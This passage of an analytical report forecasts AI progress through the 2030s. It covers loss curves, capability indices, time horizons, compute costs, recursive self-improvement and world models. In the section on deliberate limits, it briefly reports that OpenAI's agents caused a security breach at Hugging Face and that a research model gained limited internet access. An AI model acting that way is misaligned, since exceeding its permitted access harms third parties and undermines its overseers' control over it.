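The recent fall in loss is also hard to convert into compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows E, the irreducible loss, for this test text. Assuming that DeepMind's exponent applies and that the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76, the fall would be equivalent to using three times the compute if E were zero, about 17 times if E were 0.5, and about 60 times if E were 0.6.

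Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. 机器之心 lists its models' losses as falling from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR sees a faster fall in 2026 here too, but less clearly.

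How clear the speed-up is depends largely on which model is used as the end point. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and slightly more slowly, by 0.017 a year, from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, which came out in September with a loss of 0.243. Ending at Fable 5.2 instead makes the recent rate somewhat higher than the old one. Ending at an unreleased November model that Anthropic disclosed, with a loss of 0.225, raises the recent rate to 0.043 a year, about double the old one. But including that model biases the comparison toward a faster recent rate, because the earlier models are dated by release even though they also existed inside the company before then.

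### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

Part of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the graph would understate GPT-4o's performance and the progress made before 2026. That could exaggerate the break, but it could not cause the fall during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

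Newer models may also do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous writing were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. OpenAI's models could be an exception, but measurement error alone probably doesn't explain a fall this large.

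A more convincing explanation is that OpenAI's progress was delayed and then arrived all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use chips it already had in a few closely spaced runs. gw thinks this should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

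The published losses fit this account well. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the recent rate. OpenAI had already got well below GPT-4's loss by February 2025, with GPT-4.5, a year before the bend. Anthropic's loss kept falling over the same years, apart from a pause in 2024, and its later speed-up was smaller than OpenAI's, as expected if a long stall explains most of OpenAI's speed-up. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, probably during 2027.

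Research can advance even when loss stays flat, because a developer can use an efficiency gain to build a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss. In December 2025, an OpenAI vice president told Fortune (2025) that GPT-5.2 included improvements in pretraining, although its loss was close to GPT-4's.

The explanation that would matter most for the 2030s is that AI is now speeding up AI research. METR investigated this with unusual access to Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

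The public evidence is about capability scores instead of loss, and it is mixed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once by a factor of about two, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first speed-up, which most people attribute to reinforcement learning. The second could have the same cause, arriving later at Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by another LessWrong user, replots METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and finds that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. The jump would come from the models' size, and the steeper slope could come from using Mythos for research.

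OpenAI's loss probably fell faster in 2026, mostly because of the backlog, with some unknown contribution from AI assistance. A lasting sevenfold acceleration is possible, but there is little evidence for it so far because the new line covers less than a year of one company's models. Pachocki thinks many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Losses published next year will be much better evidence than this year's.

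### Gains from data and from model design

A forecast also needs a rate for efficiency gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the gains due to better training recipes from those due to better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data and the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

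The researchers scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much compute each improvement saved. They could not compare the models by loss, because a model does better on test text that resembles its training data. Over the six years, newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0 times, and newer model designs improved it 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and if they multiply, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

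The 2019 data was about nine billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to select the text that improves models most.

The experiment probably understates the value of model design. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 100 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest models. Much research on model design aims to make very large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable or fitting the calculation into memory. Some designs also save more compute as runs get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

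Data quality may matter less for large models. Patel and Han argue that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. They did not test synthetic data, which leading developers use heavily. If it is a poor substitute for new human text, the main source of past gains could run out. But comparing data sets by experiment is work that AI researchers could automate early.

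As a rough projection, if methods keep improving by 1.9 times a year for four years, the total improvement would be 12 times. Together with 50 times the compute, that is equivalent to about 600 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. This would multiply the reducible loss by 0.37, compared with 0.55 from the extra compute alone.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Loss doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. The table compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures.

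| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is much less capable. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had equal losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

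The capability gained from a given drop in loss isn't stable either. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, capability rose by 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by only 1.9 points, even though reinforcement learning also improved. A forecaster who applied the first rate to the second pair would have predicted nearly twice the actual gain.

Ivanov estimated that about half of the progress in open models, with a range of 35% to 75%, came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other changes after pretraining. Among the 19 open models he studied, released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year for models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open models. He is unsure whether the estimate holds for the leading closed models.

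Reinforcement learning raises scores in two ways. It improves the model's reasoning at a given length, and it teaches the model to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, which take more inference compute. In October 2025, Ord argued that most of the gain comes from the longer chains and that reinforcement learning itself scales badly.

Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. Data from o3 fitted the same pattern. Ord then used outside estimates that 100 times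 more pretraining compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. On those estimates, matching a step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets little information from each attempt. It may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on its prediction of every token.

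Developers got good results from reinforcement learning because they initially used very little compute for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the cost of training. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that future progress would rely on longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

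Ord's arithmetic is sound, but progress has not slowed since. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. One reply to Ord is that the exchange rate comes from an early method and a single exam. As with pretraining, developers can make reinforcement learning more efficient, for example by choosing better practice tasks, and then the old curve no longer applies. A better base model may also learn more from each attempt. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's losses show that it started improving again.

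Ord could still be right that reinforcement learning is getting more expensive, since larger budgets and OpenAI's return to pretraining could also explain the progress after October 2025. Still, that progress shows that forecasters shouldn't assume a sudden stop. Longer reasoning also matters for automation, because a model that needs 30 times as many tokens to do a job may be able to do it but cost too much to use.

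### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are poor measures of progress over many years. Easy benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%, and hard ones can't distinguish between early models because they all score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by jointly estimating benchmark difficulty and model ability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the statistical model for a similar index of mathematics questions. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. When a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the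 difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one two units above succeeds 88% of the time. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ivanov cites 16.6 points a year for Epoch AI's trend, so the rate depends somewhat on the version of the data. For scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023.

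The step from 130 to 140 on the index may not be the same amount of improvement as the step from 160 to 170, and a straight line on this scale might be a curve on another. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, many of which test mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest.

Test conditions can also change a score more than months of progress would. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5. Anthropic, which tests its own models in their best internal configuration, gives it 169.9 on its internal version of the index, a difference equal to half a year of progress at the current rate. The gap is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to figure out without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard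 set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person a working day, though the model itself may take much less time.

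METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI later estimated that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. In April 2026, it reported that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models best fit three capability measures, including time horizon, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. At twice the original rate, the horizon would double every three and a half months.

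These differences become enormous over a few years. Suppose a model can now do tasks that take a person one working day. If task length doubles every seven months, in four years the model could do tasks that take about six months. Doubling every five months would bring it to about three years, and doubling every three and a half months to more than 50 years. The last figure is not a useful forecast, because nobody can time people on 50-year tasks and few jobs include a task that long.

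The human completion times for the tasks the method already uses are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would also be affected if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

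METR itself warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that measurement is getting harder. Longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people, so there are few tasks long enough to test the best models.

### Checks against real work

Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a way to tell whether the answer is right, but most jobs don't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

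A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly two years of progress if horizons double every five months. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam's benchmark figures are estimates based on ECI scores, not METR's own measurements. Even so, a one-week horizon on a benchmark does not necessarily mean a model can do a week of somebody's job.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a more direct test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that people had done for pay and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

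That is fast progress on paid work, and it weighs against the view that benchmark gains are mostly empty. It also shows how badly a general index can predict performance on a particular kind of work. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by only two points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but it completes about twice as many freelance projects. One likely reason is that a project counts only if all of it is good enough, so a small improvement can turn many near misses into successes at once.

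The index covers self-contained projects that a client can hand over in a written brief. It leaves out work that depends on knowing an organisation, dealing with colleagues or keeping something running for months. A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote jobs.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The table shows how the pace of progress changes on measures that cover roughly the same years.

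| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Where the break falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | February 2026 |
| Anthropic's loss, up to Opus 5.5 | 0.020 a year | 0.017 a year | April 2026 |
| Anthropic's loss, with the latest internal model | 0.020 a year | 0.043 a year | April 2026 |
| ECI | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 | Steady | Steady | None found |

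Readers could cite the first row as evidence that AI is suddenly taking off, or the second or last as evidence that progress has not sped up. WeirdML V2 tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that it shows no acceleration because each model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend might be hard to detect.

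OpenAI's loss and ECI both show large breaks, but more than a year apart. Loss was nearly flat in 2024 and 2025, while ECI rose quickly, and then fell steeply in 2026 with no matching break in ECI. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. Improvement in that skill would have raised benchmark scores while loss was flat. Under this explanation, better pretraining in 2026 provided some of the improvement that had previously come from longer reasoning. If that is right, both measures are accurate, but neither gives the overall rate of progress by itself.

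The safest approach is to choose the measure closest to the question before looking at the trend. Loss suits a question about pretraining, and the Remote Labor Index suits one about freelance work. A forecaster should also check whether a break in the trend remains after dropping the newest model, leaving out internal models, or moving the starting date by a year.

### Capability by 2030

The ECI is the best single scale for a general projection, because it covers gains from both stages of training and has a fairly steady recent trend. A reasonable median forecast is for the top score to keep rising by 14 points a year, from about 162 in mid-2026 to about 225 at the end of 2030. That is an increase of 63 points, compared with 36 between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

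An 80% range for the annual increase is 7 to 20 points. The low end is about how much scores would rise each year if pretraining or the later stages stopped contributing. The high end is based partly on Anthropic's version of the index, on which scores rose by 7.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. That pace is well above 20 points a year, but three months is too short to extrapolate over four years. For paid work, a reasonable estimate is an 80% chance that some agent passes 80% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028.

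The earlier claim about capability requires a model with ten times the compute, built by the same methods, to fail at least a quarter less often on tasks that take a person a week or more, which is harder than it appears. Suppose that mistakes fall by 30%, in line with reducible loss, and that a single mistake ruins a task. If a task has 50 steps and the smaller model gets 1% of steps wrong, failures drop from 39% to 30%, which only just meets the requirement. With 100 steps, they drop from 63% to 50%, which falls short. Reinforcement learning might teach models to notice and fix their mistakes, which would help the larger model if it learns the skill better. A reasonable probability that the claim holds is 65%, provided that a developer publishes a suitable comparison.

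## Extending the projection through the 2030s

A forecast for 2030 can draw on chips companies have ordered and sites they are building or planning. A forecast for 2040 can only extend trends, some of which cannot last that long. Growth of 2.7 times a year, the central estimate up to 2030, would make the largest training run another 20,000 times larger between 2030 and 2040.

### Where the growth comes from

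The compute in a training run is the product of the cluster's cost, the operations per second each dollar buys, and the length of the run. Epoch AI's figures roughly fit a split in which spending doubles each year, each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations per second, and runs get 1.7 times longer. Multiplied together, these make compute grow about fivefold a year.

Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth first, once runs reach about nine months. After that, growth depends on spending and better hardware. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, an illustrative rate slightly below the recent one, developers would have to spend 2.9 times as much each year to keep compute growing fourfold a year.

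Even a yearly doubling soon becomes very expensive. If the leading cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, as past trends suggest, and each year's successor costs twice as much, the price reaches $1.6 trillion in 2033. That would be a little over 1% of today's world output of around $120 trillion a year, a conceivable share for one project. The cost would then reach $12.8 trillion in 2036 and $205 trillion in 2040, more than the world would produce that year if output grew 3% annually.

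The practical ceiling is much lower. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or $30 trillion a year, in everything from houses to power stations. If three rival developers each built a $1.6 trillion cluster in the same year, they would need about 16% of that total. Raising the money would also be hard. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funds in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which is less than the cost of one such cluster. Spending on the largest cluster will probably stop doubling between $500 billion and $2 trillion, which this schedule reaches between 2031 and 2033.

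If spending then levels off and only hardware improves, a tenfold increase in compute takes almost seven years. With compute growing fourfold each year, it takes about 20 months.

### How far efficiency can go

With a flat budget, further scaling depends entirely on efficiency. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) notes that scaling laws measure the arithmetic a model requires, regardless of how the chips carry it out. The energy used is that arithmetic divided by the efficiency of the whole system, including chips, number formats and software. Each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last, so energy use rises steeply unless efficiency keeps doubling. On a fixed energy budget, using ten times the compute requires efficiency to double about 3.3 times.

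Lu also gives a formula for progress on a constant power budget. With the exponent of 0.154 from DeepMind's scaling law, the reducible loss would fall over ten years by 31% if efficiency stayed constant and by 50% if it doubled every two years. Both figures are too optimistic, because the formula adds up a decade of computing as if a single model could use all of it.

The argument is mostly arithmetic, and it cannot show how often efficiency will double. Lu cites a doubling of efficiency in image recognition every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, halving about every three months. These rates measure different things, and neither is a forecast for the 2030s.

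Physical limits leave plenty of room for more efficient chips. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the limit at 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit operations per joule at room temperature, while current AI hardware manages about 10¹² FLOP per joule. One FLOP involves many bit operations. If we assume 10,000 for illustration, the limit is still 35,000 times today's efficiency, and hardware that becomes 1.4 times as efficient each year would take 31 years to reach it.

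Engineering limits could come much sooner. Some of the recent efficiency gains came from using shorter numbers. Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak efficiency ten times higher for running models with 4-bit numbers than for training them with 16-bit numbers. Little is left to cut below four bits, however. The B200's successor, the R200, performs fewer peak 4-bit operations per joule, although faster memory and connections should make a full rack more efficient. The brain's efficiency suggests that much better hardware is possible. Sharma estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware, but estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of 100.

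### What slower compute growth would do to capability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI agents. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find. Because compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute doubled half as often, the time horizon would too.

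For example, suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows 4 times a year. If compute growth falls to 1.4 times a year, each doubling takes 29 months. Going from week-long tasks to month-long ones would then take about five years instead of 14 months.

The researchers used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for an 80% success rate. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown.

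The researchers checked the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same and the compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted but seemed to flatten for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

The forecast dates are probably too late, because they start from a seven-month doubling time and progress has since sped up. The proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth matters more for the 2030s, but it depends on the assumption that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result, since halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change the result completely, but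 the model excludes them by assumption.

### Revenue that pays for larger runs

Better models earn more money, which buys more compute for the next models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pass $4 trillion in four years.

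So far, though, outside investors finance much of what AI developers spend. Customers will pay trillions only if AI does a lot of valuable work for them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Workers receive about half of world output. If AI took over 5% of their work at current prices, it would bring in about $3 trillion a year, though competition would probably reduce that. Such revenue could pay for a $1.6 trillion cluster, but hardly for a $12.8 trillion one. Revenue is therefore likely to delay the ceiling by a few years, unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

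### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people, and will not necessarily reach that point.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback must be for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their condition is:

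return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

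The actual gain appears to be less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or 9% per point, compounded. A 15% gain per point would have multiplied productivity more than ninefold. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising.

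The conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the other inputs stay the same, a rate of tenfold a year, which is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the acceleration would already be under way. The rate of 1.9 times a year from Patel and Han's experiments raises the threshold to 26%. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

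The case for acceleration rests partly on how much room for improvement remains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood. It gives about an even chance that progress would accelerate once AI can improve its own software. That is reasonable if AI can do all of the research, because a return to research of 1 is on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Full automation may also come early in the 2030s. METR's *Notes* include a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

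The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments that need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four laboratories. In one of their models, researchers and compute could largely replace each other, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of one helped little without more of the other. Many past algorithmic improvements also helped mainly in larger training runs, so a halt in compute growth could slow algorithmic progress too.

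Acceleration in one part of the work can also run out. If training consists of two steps that use equal compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, total compute falls by almost half. Further progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, and think AI may improve faster at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than at everything else.

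In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines compute and efficiency, would triple by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8%. Since then AI has become much more useful in research, so those figures now look somewhat low. A spurt of a few years is still more likely than an acceleration that lasts through the 2030s.

### Deliberate limits

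Developers or governments could also stop scaling before a lack of money does. OpenAI has already paused twice. In August 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to a security breach that OpenAI's agents caused at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and to signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

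These pauses hardly affect a ten-year forecast. Together they lasted about 25 days. If developers lost that much time every year, annual compute growth would fall from 2.7 times to about 2.5 times. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, which is equivalent to losing about two months' growth once. Only a much longer pause, or one that many developers joined, would change the trend. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a coordinated pause with staff, but rivals might not agree. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down.

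The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit scaling either. Its commitments are voluntary, and none of them caps training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". Under the deadlines that followed, the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

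OpenAI's proposed shared limits, based partly on pretraining loss, come closer to a cap. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they would make caution less of a disadvantage, because a developer that waited would know that its rivals had to wait too. But the proposal doesn't specify where the limits would lie. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay under a loss limit and still build a much more capable model, unless the proposal's other tests detected those gains.

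Laws could go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed the bill. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules based on capability, which could delay a dangerous model without limiting the size of training runs in general.

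Local opposition may constrain data centre construction more in the near term. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback. But cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion, less than half the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2030.

### Three paths for the 2030s

All three paths in the table start from the central estimate of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2030. The growth rates are illustrative, and the probabilities are rough judgements.

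| Path | Probability | Growth in the largest run | Largest run by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending levels off | 55% | 2 times a year to 2033, then 1.4 | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| AI speeds up its own progress | 25% | 2.7 times a year to 2035, then 1.4 | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Deliberate limits hold | 20% | Doubles once by 2035, then 1.4 times a year | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

If spending levels off, AI will keep improving, but more slowly. Once compute growth falls to 1.4 times a year, ECI scores would rise by about 8 points a year if efficiency gains continued at their old pace, or about 5 if they slowed in proportion to compute, compared with 14 recently. The first sign of a spending slowdown would be that developers stop starting sites larger than their last ones, which should be visible about two years before the slowdown affects training runs. Another sign would be AI revenue growing more slowly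 than the cost of new clusters.

On the accelerating path, capability would rise faster than growth in compute can account for. A good test is whether ECI gains at least 28 points a year, twice the recent rate, for two years in a row while compute growth stays the same or falls. Scores on tests of varied paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index, would also have to rise faster. If only scores in mathematics and programming did, the acceleration would matter less for the rest of the economy.

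Deliberate limits and a shortage of money would both stop the largest training runs from growing, but they would affect the chip market differently. If money ran short, chip orders and prices would fall. Under deliberate limits, developers would keep buying chips to serve customers while holding their training runs below a published threshold, enforced by outside inspectors and penalties.

Across all three paths, a reasonable median for the largest run by the end of 2040 is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with an 80% range from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³² FLOP.

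## What the other approaches to AI are

The main candidates to replace today's dominant approach to AI by 2035 are world models, neurosymbolic systems, agents that learn from their own experience, and brain-inspired systems that never stop learning. Their supporters agree that larger language models will not be enough but disagree about what is missing, and some think the other candidates are mistakes. Widespread doubt about language models is therefore weak evidence for any single alternative.

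### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, wants world models to let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (Associated Press, *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots*, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more by watching the world than a chatbot learns from all the text online.

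LeCun has often supported this by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about twice the size of the largest known text training sets of 2024. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Developers now train many models on images and video as well as text.

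LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops the prediction of raw data. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including details nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that summarise what is in a scene. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a robot controller this way:

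1. They hid parts of internet videos. An encoder network turned the visible parts into embeddings, and a predictor network learned to guess the embeddings of the hidden parts.
2. They froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It learned to predict the next frame's embedding from the current frame and the arm's movement.
3. They gave the system a picture of the goal. It computed the likely result of 800 candidate movements, kept those that came closest to the goal, generated new candidates near them, and repeated this ten times. The robot made the best movement and the system planned again.

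An encoder could make the first step trivial by giving every video the same embedding. Assran and colleagues prevented this by taking the correct answers from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents it more simply, with a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out, and trains in a few hours on a single chip.

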